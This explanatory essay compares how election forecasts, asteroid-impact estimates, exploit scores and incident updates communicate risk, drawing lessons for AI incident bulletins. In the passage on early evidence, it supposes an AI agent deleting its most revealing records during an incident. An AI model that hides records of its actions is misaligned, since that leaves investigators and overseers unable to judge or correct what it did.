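Later versions of the needle let readers switch the jitter off. The Times also became more careful about its forecasts. Before the 2018 congressional elections, Amanda Cox, who edited the paper's data section, said the paper would not reduce the polls to a single number, "in part because I feel like I still don't know how to do it". The live needle returned in November, and The New York Times' *What Is the Needle?* (2018) told readers not to expect it until votes had been counted. CJR noted afterwards that the paper had used the needle more cautiously, though it had some technical glitches.

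In 2020, when far more people voted by post because of the pandemic, the Times limited its presidential needles to Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. Those states published enough detail for the model to account for the difference between postal and in-person votes. The Times brought back a national needle in 2024, after warning that a strike by its technology staff might prevent it from running.

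The case for a live forecast is stronger than the case for the needle's jitter. Without a forecast, people watch the running totals, which can badly mislead them when one party's areas finish counting first. A model that accounts for which places have reported can correct for this. Critics answer that most readers need no information before the final result, and that a minute-by-minute probability makes them anxious for hours when they have no decision to make. This is a fair objection to the needle, since most people have voted or can no longer vote by the time it appears. It applies less to an AI incident, where customers can still protect themselves, for example by changing a password.

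### FiveThirtyEight's false swing in 2018

Early results can mislead a forecaster, as happened with FiveThirtyEight's live model on the same night in 2018. That morning, the model had given the Republicans a 12.5% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, but at around 8:15 p.m. it gave them 60%. Howe (2018), in *Nate Silver Calls Timeout on Election Forecast as 538 Model Moves Drastically*, reports that the odds were changing by the minute and that Silver announced a correction. Silver wrote that the forecast was "definitely being too aggressive" and would now wait for news organisations to project winners instead of relying on partial counts. The Democrats won the House comfortably.

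The error had effects outside the site. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found in *Projecting Confidence* that the betting market PredictIt also moved above 50% for the Republicans. US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which financial experts attributed to the chance of a Republican House and higher inflation. Little else was happening at the time to explain the rise. Decision Desk HQ, which had given the Democrats a 95.9% chance, blamed the doubts that night on early Senate results and "sensitive live forecasts" in its *2018 Midterm Forecasting model analysis* (2018).

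Going from 12.5% to 60% and then to zero adds up to about 0.59 of movement, more than five times the expected 0.11. That alone would not have proved the model wrong, because a sound forecast that starts at 12.5% can reach 60% as often as one time in five (0.125 ÷ 0.6 = 21%). The cause Silver identified is stronger evidence. The model overreacted because it treated the first votes as more representative than they were.

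For example, suppose that a state's cities and countryside each cast half the votes, and that the Democrat wins 60% in the cities and 45% in the countryside. She wins the state with 52.5%. If the countryside counts faster and supplies 80% of the first million votes, she has 48% of them. A model that treated these votes as a random sample would have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, so it would give her almost no chance of winning. Counting more rural votes would lower that estimate further.

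The first evidence in an AI incident, like the first votes counted on election night, is not a random sample. Investigators start with the logs that are easiest to find or the alert that looked worst. This evidence could make the incident seem much more serious than it is, or much less serious if the agent deleted its most revealing records. A sound estimate has to account for how the evidence was selected as well as how much there is.

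*Election Night 2026* (Morris, 2026) describes a live model for the November 2026 congressional elections that avoids the mistake. The model starts with 40,000 simulated elections, each with a result for every Senate and House race. As real results come in, it gives more weight to the simulations that match them. If one party does better than expected in one state, its chances also rise in states that tended to go the same way in the simulations.

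The model includes the votes already reported but does not project a race from the running total, because the remaining votes often lean differently. Once a county has finished or nearly finished counting, the model compares the result with the county's vote in the last presidential election. Where officials report a large batch of ballots late, the model uses its earlier forecast until the batch arrives. It detects real upsets later than a model that updates with every vote, but the delay is reasonable because it also produces fewer false signals of an upset.

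### What people do with an 87% chance of winning

Even a correct probability can mislead. Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, and others saw both. All of them then estimated both figures. In the most lopsided version of the race, the correct answers were 55% of the vote and an 87% chance of winning:

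| Forecast shown | Average estimate of vote share | Average estimate of chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide, while those who saw the vote share thought the race was almost even. Across all groups, 38% gave the same number for both questions, and 8.6% of those who saw only a probability repeated it as the vote share. Adding a margin of error to the vote share made no difference to any of the answers.

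The two figures are hard to convert because the chance of winning depends on how accurate the polls are. If polling errors follow a normal distribution,

chance of winning = Φ((expected share − 50) ÷ typical error)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. Gelman (2020), in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, uses the example of a candidate at 52% with a typical error of two percentage points. News reports would once have called this a statistical tie, yet it implies an 84% chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues cite research that the real error in polls is often about twice as large as the stated one. With an error of four points, 84% becomes 69%. They blame underestimated errors for the many forecasts in 2016 that put Clinton above 90%.

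In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a game that imitated an election. Each player belonged to a team and received $15. Players could pay $1 to vote, which made their team more likely to win. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning. Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower when the chance of winning was 20 points away from 50% than when it was 50%, and 6.9 points lower when it was 40 points away. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect on turnout.

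That contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the estimated effects per percentage point were similar, at 0.17 for the probability and a very uncertain 0.13 for the vote share. The probability has more influence mainly because it moves much further from 50%. Voting was also unprofitable in most rounds. It paid only if a player had more than a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote, so players who abstained in a lopsided contest were making the more profitable choice.

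Westwood and colleagues suggested that forecasts could have lowered turnout enough to matter in 2016, when Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Wisconsin by 0.8. Clinton complained that "the percentages kept being thrown at people". In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, the researchers acknowledged that they could not say definitively whether forecasts decided the election.

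Silver replied that the paper should not have been published, because its own data show that people are underconfident when they see probabilities. Gelman, a statistician, could find no evidence for this, but the data support Silver on one point, since people who saw an 87% chance of winning put it at only 69.9%. The same people overestimated the winner's share of the vote by almost ten percentage points. Whether they were overconfident therefore depends on the question, and it isn't clear which answer determines whether people vote.

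Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who ran similar experiments at the same time, agreed that probabilities make a race look more one-sided. In one of their studies, people who saw Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. But Urminsky pointed out that vote shares make a race look closer than it is, and that the distortion is smallest in close races, where a few lost votes matter most. Their four studies of voting intentions, with 854 participants, found no significant effect.

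Westwood's team replied that people saying they will vote is weak evidence that they will. In the team's own survey, 93% said they would vote whatever the forecast, which left little room to detect a change. Gelman also thought the null result was too noisy to be conclusive, though he doubted that one number could have a large effect on something as well publicised as a presidential election. The evidence that people misread the probabilities is therefore much stronger than the evidence that misreading them changes who votes.

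Forecasters have tried several remedies. In 2018, FiveThirtyEight began to write "6 in 7" instead of 84.7%, and CNN's forecast dropped the probability and gave a range of seats. Neither would be enough for a bulletin on an AI incident, which has to convey both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

A reader of Gelman's post added that forecasters should allow for the effect of publishing the forecast. If supporters of the favourite stay home because a forecast gives her a 90% chance of winning, her chance is no longer 90%. A developer has the same problem when it announces that a stolen password is only 5% likely to be misused. That figure might be right if customers still change their passwords, but too low if the announcement persuades them not to.

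## Asteroid 2024 YR4: a risk that rose before it vanished

In early 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on December 22, 2032 rose from 1.2% to 3.1% in three weeks and then fell to 0.004% in six days. The estimates moved only because astronomers learned more. Publishing a forecast can't change an asteroid's path the way it can change whether people vote or replace a password.

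A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. Astronomers first put its diameter at 40 to 90 metres and later at about 60. The one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people was about 20 metres across. The estimates below come from Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA's planetary defence office, and from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*:

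| Date | NASA's estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | First orbit calculations |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% | |
| January 27 | 1.2% | Estimate passes the 1% threshold for a formal notice |
| January 29 | 1.3% | First formal notice |
| Early February | 2.3% | Full moon then stops observations for a week |
| February 18 | 3.1% | First measurements after the gap |
| February 19 | 1.5% | |
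| February 20 | 0.28% | |
| February 24 | 0.004% | Final notice |

The peak was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. Apophis, a much larger asteroid, had reached 2.7% in 2004, but only for a few days.

### Why the estimate rose

Astronomers calculate which orbits fit their measurements of an asteroid. For 2024 YR4, those orbits gave a long, thin strip of possible positions on the day of the possible impact in 2032. The chance of impact was the share of the strip that Earth covered, with more likely positions counting for more.

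In a simplified version, the strip has 100 equally likely places and Earth is in one of them, so the chance of impact is 1%. New measurements rule out 68 places. If Earth's place is among the 32 that remain, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Later measurements rule out more places, including Earth's, and the chance drops to zero.

The asteroid has a 32% chance of being in the group of 32 places that includes Earth. A 1% estimate therefore has about a one in three chance of rising to 1/32, or 3.1%, and otherwise falls to zero. The average of the two outcomes is 0.32 × 1/32 + 0.68 × 0 = 1%, so the estimate is sound even though it may soon triple. Of 100 asteroids that start at 1%, about 32 would reach 3.1%, and 31 of those would miss.

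The real strip had no sharp ends, so the estimate passed through 1.5% and 0.28% as it fell. Earth stayed in the strip so long partly because the asteroid will come fairly close, at roughly the distance of the Moon. The strip was about 2 million km long in early February, and the positions ruled out first were mostly the distant ones.

The European Space Agency (ESA) tried to explain this on February 6 but got the arithmetic wrong. It said the strip was 160 times as wide as Earth and gave the ratio as about 1.8%, but 1 in 160 is 0.6%. The difference is mostly because the asteroid's most likely positions were close to Earth, which ESA mentioned in its post but did not connect to the discrepancy. If the positions followed a normal distribution centred on Earth, with the ends of the strip three standard deviations away, Earth would cover 1.5% of the probability. Earth's gravity also pulls in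 asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss, which makes the target about 30% wider and raises the figure to 2.0%, close to ESA's estimate.

### Three calculations before the first notice

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies, had agreed years earlier to issue a notice when an asteroid larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

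NASA, ESA and NEODyS, a centre in Italy, each calculate that chance from the same telescope measurements but with different methods. Their first results for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of each other, but the difference was enough to put the asteroid on different levels of the Torino scale, which grades asteroids from 0 to 10 by size and chance of impact. NASA's figure gave level 0 and the other two gave level 1.

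The disagreement later grew. In the third week of January, NASA's estimate was 0.5%, NEODyS's was 0.89% and ESA's was 0.99%. The centres met on January 22 and 23 to compare which measurements they trusted and how they handled timing errors. They accepted minor differences but agreed that all three should cross 1% at the same time, according to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a presentation by the NASA analyst who did much of the work. All three estimates crossed 1% on January 27.

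This spared the public a confusing dispute over whether the asteroid had reached the threshold. It also made the three centres' agreement weaker evidence than it seemed. Comparing results can expose a software error or a poor choice of data, but one bad measurement could mislead all three centres. The network guarded against this by encouraging two or three telescopes to observe in each period. The centres kept their own methods, and their highest estimates still ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%. Having three centres also helped on January 8, when wildfires in California forced NASA's centre to evacuate and shut down its servers.

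Because the estimated chance of impact had passed 1%, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, notified the agency's leaders and other parts of the US government, including its emergency management agency, on the evening of January 28. Her emails included the sentence "This is not an exercise."

A day later, IAWN sent *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) to the UN's space office and to the chair of an international group that plans missions against asteroids. The notice gave the probability, the date, the centres responsible and the regions where the asteroid might land. The UN office forwarded it to member states on January 30. IAWN had never sent such a notice outside an exercise.

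The asteroid also moved to Torino level 3, which calls for attention from the public and officials if the possible impact is less than ten years away. The mission planning group had its own threshold, a 1% chance of impact within 50 years by an asteroid larger than 50 metres. In early February, the group judged that it was too early to plan a specific mission and planned to reconsider around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view. Crossing the 1% threshold therefore meant that people had to share information, but they did not have to commit to a mission costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

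### The forecast of the forecast

Farnocchia also estimated how the probability of impact might change. He took orbits that fitted the existing data, simulated the measurements telescopes would make if each were the true orbit, and recalculated the probability as he added those measurements.

On February 4 he presented the results to the network. They showed that the estimate would probably fall below 0.1% before the asteroid faded from view in April. But there was a "non-negligible" possibility that a significant risk would remain until the asteroid returned in 2028, and in the worst case the estimate would exceed 20%. The presentation gave no probability for the worst case, but we can calculate an upper limit. The estimate was about 1.5% at the time, and a sound estimate that starts there can reach 20% at most 7.5% of the time.

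NASA's estimate may have been too low in January, judging by an earlier forecast of this kind. Around January 12, Farnocchia told Fast that there was a 70% chance of the estimate rising above 1%. A sound estimate can have that chance only if it is already at least 0.7%, and NASA's was still 0.55% nine days later. ESA's and NEODyS's higher figures would have been compatible with his forecast. The simulation behind the forecast may have used different assumptions from the published estimate, but a mismatch like this is a good reason to check both.

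According to Borzych, the simulations helped the planetary defence office advise NASA's leaders. They could have helped the public too.

### What the public heard

The public did hear that the risk estimate might go up. On February 6, ESA expected it to change by "first rising and then falling" if the asteroid followed the usual pattern, and warned that there might not be enough data to rule out an impact before the asteroid disappeared from view. In an early February update, NASA said the risk might vanish or continue to rise. Smithsonian Magazine reported that astronomers had predicted a rise before the fall.

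But none of these accounts gave the size of the possible changes. One more sentence would have been enough, such as "It will probably fall below 0.1% by April, but there is a small chance that it will exceed 20%." ESA's wording also made the rise sound typical, although in the simplified example only about a third of 1% estimates would triple.

Borzych judged the public messaging generally successful, because the information was open and accurate and most news coverage was not sensational. Still, news outlets often asked why the probability kept changing. Borzych based his review on interviews with 36 specialists, some 900 emails and a selection of news reports, and he worked for the office whose conduct he was assessing. We can't determine from his review how well the public understood the estimates. Wier (2026) outlines a study that includes questionnaires for the public and interviews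 with asteroid experts and emergency managers.

Officials also didn't tell the public that they considered the time available for a mission alarmingly short. Patrick Michel, a member of the network's steering committee, says in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* that eight years would have left no room for error in deflecting or destroying the asteroid, but "we didn't really say" this because experts were fairly sure the risk would go away. They were right, but if the estimate had reached 20%, people would have learned how difficult a mission would be when they were already frightened.

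Some of the reassurance was also doubtful. The Independent reported that the asteroid never scored above zero on the Palermo scale, which compares the risk from a known asteroid with the background risk, and concluded that Earth was more at risk from an unknown object. But according to Farnocchia's presentation, impacts of this size happen about once every 5,000 years, which implies a background risk of about 0.16% over the eight years to 2032. The asteroid's estimated risk peaked at 3.1%, about 20 times as high. The Palermo scale uses an older formula with a much higher background rate, which probably explains the discrepancy.

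### Publish every update, or wait?

The 3.1% estimate was based on only two new measurements, made after the full moon had hidden the asteroid from February 9 to 15. On the evening NASA released it, Farnocchia told the planetary defence office that data from another telescope would lower it to 2.5%. The next day the estimate was 1.5%. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) received an editor's note within hours of publication because its 3.1% figure was out of date.

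Toshi Hirabayashi, an asteroid researcher, argues in Georgia Tech's *How Do Scientists Calculate the Probability That an Asteroid Could Hit Earth?* (2025) that a probability without context may not usefully guide people. He suggests waiting for more data or finding a better measure. Waiting one day would have avoided the headlines about a record-breaking risk. The delay would have done little harm, because the possible impact was eight years away and almost nobody outside the space agencies had a decision to make that week.

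On February 18, nobody knew which way the next night's data would move the estimate. If officials wait to publish whenever a number looks alarming, the public will hear about worrying changes later than reassuring ones. Secrecy was also impractical because the telescope measurements were public and NASA's and ESA's software posted new results automatically.

NASA's attempt to hold back maps of where the asteroid might land did little good. It asked other organisations not to publish them because they were premature, but an amateur put a fairly accurate one online anyway. A newspaper then redrew that map, wrongly adding several countries, and smaller papers copied the mistake. An official map with a clear explanation would at least have given editors something to check against.

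A smaller problem was that NASA's approval process led it to publish information somewhat later than ESA, which gave a few news outlets the impression that NASA was not engaged. NASA's calculation centre has suggested approving basic facts in advance, such as the current probability, the Torino level and the dates when telescopes can see the asteroid, so that staff can publish them without asking senior managers each time.

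One compromise would be to keep the automatic figures public and make announcements at fixed times, with an explanation. Astronomers know the dates of full moons years ahead, so an update in early February could have said that the full moon would prevent new measurements for a week and that the next few measurements might change the estimate sharply.

Other astronomers needed to hear about the asteroid much sooner than the public. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance precisely, but NASA's Goldstone radar could have reached 2024 YR4 only until about December 29. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, told Borzych that his team would have tried if someone had texted them by December 28, and a detection could have made the estimated risk negligible before it became news. The asteroid's importance wasn't clear by then, so the threshold for sending such a text would have had to be very low. Asteroids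 reach Torino level 1 only two or three times a year, and a false alarm takes up a few hours of telescope time. In April 2025, NASA and the network tried out automatic alerts to observers when an asteroid reaches that level.

### When an empty search counts

Astronomers also looked for the asteroid in old photographs. One set, from September 2016, covered the place where it would have been if it were on course to hit Earth. It did not appear there, but its absence may not have ruled out an impact.

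But the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to show up. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) explains that the images did not meet the field's written conditions for treating an empty search as proof. The centres therefore left the images out of the calculation, and ESA (2025) explained the rule to a reader who asked why. AI developers have no equivalent standard for deciding when "no evidence found" justifies a lower risk estimate.

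New measurements from some of the world's largest telescopes brought the estimate below 1% on February 20, and the network monitored it for a few more days to make sure. Its rules require a notice when a risk drops below the threshold, so the all-clear did not depend on someone remembering to announce it.

IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) went to the same UN office and planning group as the first notice. It restated the 1% threshold and the 3.1% peak, gave the new probability as 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, and named the three centres that had calculated it. It also ruled out any significant risk for the next century and gave the dates when telescopes could see the asteroid again. Anyone who had read only the first notice could tell from this one what had changed and why. By contrast, Hugging Face corrected its account of the July 2026 break-in with an unannounced edit.

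### The Moon is safe too

As the risk to Earth disappeared, the asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon rose for the same geometric reason. It was 0.8% on February 19, 2025, 1.7% on February 24 and 4.3% by June. By then the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground to see.

The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again on February 18 and 26, 2026, and NASA (2026) announced on March 5 that it would miss the Moon by about 21,200 km. NASA explained that the new data had only made the prediction more precise and that the asteroid's path had not changed. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the observations reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 32, leaving a standard error of 800 km. The prediction would have to be off by more than 26 standard errors for the asteroid to hit the Moon. The same data rule out an impact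 with Earth for the next 100 years.

The correction did not reach everyone. On September 28, 2026, almost seven months after NASA's announcement, the news site bdnews24 published *Earth is in the clear* (2026), whose headline continued "but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon".

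## Cybersecurity: daily exploitation probabilities and incident updates

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each of more than 318,000 publicly known software flaws a new probability every day. A score of 0.035 means a 3.5% chance that someone, somewhere, will try to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. EPSS therefore specifies both the event and the time window, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do in the summer of 2026. During an attack or outage, however, security teams report mostly in words, which can also mislead, as an outage at the internet company Cloudflare showed in November 2025.

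### How EPSS produces its scores

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, runs the project, and the company Empirical Security produces the scores. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe version 3, a machine learning model trained on 192,035 flaws, in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. To find out which flaws attackers were using, they collected 6.4 million observations from security companies' sensors around the world. Each observation was a detected attempt to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day.

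The model has 1,477 inputs, and about three-quarters of them identify the vendor of the faulty product. Others include the type of programming error, the flaw's age, how often people mention it on Twitter, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. Version 1 estimated the chance of exploitation within a year. Version 2 switched to 30 days because users were usually deciding what to repair in the next month and found the one-year estimate impractical.

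Many organisations choose what to repair by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 but does not estimate the chance of an attack. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the two approaches, with the EPSS threshold set to catch roughly the same share of exploited flaws:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to repair | Share of those repairs that address an exploited flaw | Share of exploited flaws repaired |
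|---|---|---|---|
| Repair everything rated CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | About 6% | 74.6% |
| Repair the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | 47% | Roughly the same |

About 94% of the flaws on a repair list based on CVSS are false alarms, compared with 53% on a list based on EPSS. Both lists miss about the same number of exploited flaws. EPSS does better because it uses more evidence.

The current model, version 5, replaced version 4 on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 4, against 0.514 for version 4. A random guess would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. Version 3 scored 0.779 on a similar measure in 2023, but that score isn't directly comparable because the flaws and the evidence of exploitation were different.

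These figures come from people who build the model, and they only measure how well it ranks flaws. If every score were halved, the ranking would stay the same, but a team that repairs only flaws scoring above a set threshold would leave too many unrepaired. Such a team also needs good calibration. Empirical Security says it improved the calibration in version 5, but its announcement gives no figures.

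### Where the scores fall short

EPSS has the least evidence when a flaw is new. The sensors mostly detect attacks that match known patterns, so they can miss attacks on a flaw until someone has identified their pattern.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested version 4 on recent flaws. They took each flaw's scores 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% by EPSS and the top 5% by CVSS. They then checked which flaws the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added to its catalogue of exploited flaws over the next 180 days:

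| Flaws published | Later added to CISA's catalogue | In the EPSS top 5% | In the CVSS top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

The 2026 result for CVSS was partly luck. So many flaws had a rating of 9.8 that 589 of the 758 places on the list depended on publication date, and breaking the ties differently could have put anywhere from one to five of the 11 on the list. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later added to its catalogue were on neither list. EPSS caught a much smaller share here than in Empirical Security's own comparison, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because CISA's catalogue contains far fewer flaws than the sensors detect.

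The test also leaves out the flaws that attackers used first. CISA listed 70 of the flaws published in the 2025 period within a week of publication, 22 more by day 30, and 40 over the following 180 days. More than half of these listings came in the first week, when EPSS had little history for the flaws. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies that found EPSS scores are often low or missing when CISA lists a flaw.

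The EPSS score for CVE-2025-68613, a flaw from December 2025, rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% after 30 days. Over the same period its severity rating fell from 9.9 to 8.8, because Martinuz and Ceravolo's method switched to a rating from a different organisation once one was available. CISA listed the flaw in March. The early score of 3.5% was already in the top 5% for flaws of that age, so a team that dismissed every probability below 10% would have ignored almost all flaws of that age, including this one.

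Scores can also jump without any news about the flaw. According to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*, the score for that flaw rose from 0.09% to 0.69% on June 15, 2026, the day version 5 of the scoring model came into use. The new model was probably the cause, but someone watching only the daily scores might think attackers had become more interested in the flaw. Publishing the old and new models' scores side by side for a day would prevent this misunderstanding.

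Readers also have to translate the score into their own risk. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, stresses that EPSS estimates the chance of an attempt anywhere in the world. Suppose a flaw has a score of 3.5%, and one in 20 exploited flaws leads to a break-in at a given company. The company's risk from that flaw is then about 0.18%. If a break-in would cost 1,000 times as much as the repair, the repair is worth making at any risk above 0.1%, so the company should make it. Small risks also add up. If a company has 200 unrepaired flaws, each with an independent 0.5% chance of exploitation within a month, there is a 63% chance that attackers somewhere will try to exploit at least one of them in that time.

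Outsiders can test the published scores, but they can't fully check how the model produces them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data or code. The public scores change only once a day, and a few hours can matter when attackers start using a new flaw. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* offers hourly updates to paying customers.

### CISA's list of exploited flaws

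CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue applies a yes-or-no test of whether attackers have used a flaw. Once a flaw is listed, US federal civilian agencies have a deadline for dealing with it. The original 2021 rules gave them two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced those deadlines with a system based on four questions: whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether people can reach the affected computer from the internet, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack would give them total control. A CISA official explains in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* that an agency has three days to fix a flaw if at least three of the answers are yes. Other flaws get longer deadlines or can wait for the next system upgrade.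 When CISA tried the questions at one large agency, only 1% of cases needed a repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

The deadlines work like alert levels, but they also depend on how an agency responds. An agency that disconnects a vulnerable server from the internet gets more time to repair it. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance calls for agencies to check within two hours of a listing whether the flaw needs urgent treatment, and to have a report on any signs of a break-in within 72 hours.

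Unlike EPSS, the catalogue gives an instruction rather than a probability. It can't protect the first victims, because CISA has to wait for evidence of exploitation before listing a flaw. Version 3 of EPSS used the catalogue as an input, so a team that saw a flaw added to the catalogue and then saw its EPSS score rise could count the same evidence twice.

A deadline does not guarantee a repair. Tenable cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that organisations fully repaired 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Alarm fatigue may explain the drop, but so could a growing workload. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions to the catalogue in 2026 up to November 27, compared with its figure of 224 for 2025.

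### The first days of Log4Shell

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record events. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. Code that exploited the flaw became public on December 9, 2021.

By the next day, the severity rating was already at its maximum of 10, so it could not rise as the attacks multiplied. CISA also added the flaw to its catalogue on December 10, with a deadline of December 24. A week later it issued Emergency Directive 22-02, which gave agencies until December 23 to repair or disconnect affected systems reachable from the internet.

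EPSS was least suited to the speed of events. Version 1, then in use, was a simple model that estimated the chance of exploitation within a year from 16 facts about each flaw at the time of disclosure. Once attacks had begun, that chance was 100%, whatever the model calculated. Defenders now needed to know whether attackers had already entered their systems. Cloudflare later found signs of exploitation from December 1, so even an organisation that patched on the first day had reason to check for intruders.

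Severity ratings can change quickly too. The first repair was incomplete, and the remaining flaw was initially rated only 3.7 because it seemed to let attackers crash a program but do nothing more. Within days, researchers found that it could also let attackers run their own code, and the rating rose to 9.0.

Under CISA's 2026 rules, agencies would have had three days, until December 13, to patch a server exposed to Log4Shell. Log4j's developers released their second fix that day. Agencies that had met the deadline with the first fix would have had to patch again, but they would have been safer in the meantime. An early instruction can be right even if the advice is likely to change, as long as people know to check for updates.

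### Who does what during an incident

In its current incident response guide, revised in April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations prioritise incidents, estimate their size and check those estimates as the investigation continues. NIST also recommends recording what investigators do and protecting the records from tampering.

Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) is more specific about roles. One person leads the response and assigns the work, and only the operations team changes the affected systems. A separate communications lead sends regular updates so engineers don't have to stop work to answer questions. Everyone uses a shared document describing the incident's current state.

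The handbook advises declaring an incident if customers can see the problem, if fixing it requires a second team, or if an hour of concentrated work has not solved it. These escalation triggers don't depend on knowing the cause. OpenAI has a similar new rule to pause if staff can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes.

Staff use severity levels to decide how many people to call and how urgently. In its public incident response guide, the software company PagerDuty uses five levels and tells staff to choose the higher one when unsure and leave the argument for later. This is sensible when a false alarm takes up a few people's evening but a miss could let an attacker stay in the network.

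The communications lead can work from a log with three headings: known, suspected and ruled out. Each entry needs a time and supporting evidence. If investigators log a suspected attack at noon and rule it out at two, the log makes it hard to leave that theory in an afternoon statement by mistake. Promising a time for the next update also spares the team from answering the same question repeatedly, and the team can keep that promise even if nothing has changed.

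AI companies can borrow much of this from cybersecurity, but they also have to decide who may stop a model and identify who can explain its behaviour. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident response plans for AI as the third most cost-effective way to improve AI security.

### Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and protects the sites from attacks. Shortly before 11:30 UTC, it began returning error pages to people trying to reach services such as ChatGPT and X.

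In a full account published later that day, Cloudflare (2025) attributed the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05. The change made a database list some items more than once, which doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare detect automated visitors. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 items and crashed when the file exceeded it.

Cloudflare's responders first suspected that a very large attack was flooding the network with traffic. The network kept recovering and then failing again, which internal faults rarely cause, because the database produced a new file every five minutes that was sometimes good and sometimes bad. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran on another company's systems, and there had recently been a series of large attacks.

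Bayes' rule shows how reasonable people could have become too confident of an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that the responders began with a 20% chance of an attack and thought the repeated recoveries were three times as likely in an attack as in an internal fault. Their estimate would rise to 43%, and then to 88% if they also thought the status page's failure was ten times as likely in an attack. But any large outage sends worried customers to the status page, so its failure may have been almost as likely without an attack. In that case the estimate should have stayed near 43%. Cloudflare called the failure a coincidence.

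Cloudflare (2025) posted 22 updates on the status page that day. They differ in several ways from what the company later reported:

| Time (UTC) | Public statement | Cloudflare's later account |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 | The company is investigating an "internal service degradation" | Engineers began investigating at 11:32 and at first suspected an attack |
| 12:21 | Services are recovering, though errors may continue | The network was still failing, and most traffic did not return to normal until 14:30 |
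| 13:09 | "The issue has been identified" | A workaround at 13:05 had reduced the impact, but engineers were not confident of the trigger until 13:37 |
| About 13:30 | A statement to the press mentions "unusual traffic" of unknown cause | The cause was an oversized file |
| 14:42 | A fix is in place, and the company believes the incident is over | Many customers had trouble logging in from 14:40 to 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06 |

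Cloudflare's status page never mentioned an attack, but the phrase "a spike in unusual traffic" in the company's press statement led some people to suspect one, as SecurityWeek's *Cloudflare Outage Not Caused by Cyberattack* notes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Cloudflare gave USA Today this statement at around 13:30 and said it did not yet know the cause. By then, the status page had listed the issue as identified for about 20 minutes.

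Cloudflare may also have changed its first notice. Red Hot Cyber quoted the 11:48 update as referring to "an issue which potentially impacts multiple customers", without the word "internal". If Cloudflare reworded the notice later, the status page now makes the company's first public explanation look better than it was. The page doesn't mark any edits, so readers can't tell whether the wording changed.

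Cloudflare corrected the wrong impression the same day, telling Axios (2025) that there was "no evidence" of an attack and naming the oversized file as the cause. This explanation was much more reassuring than only reporting that a search had found no sign of an attack. Cloudflare's later account said outright that no attack had caused the outage.

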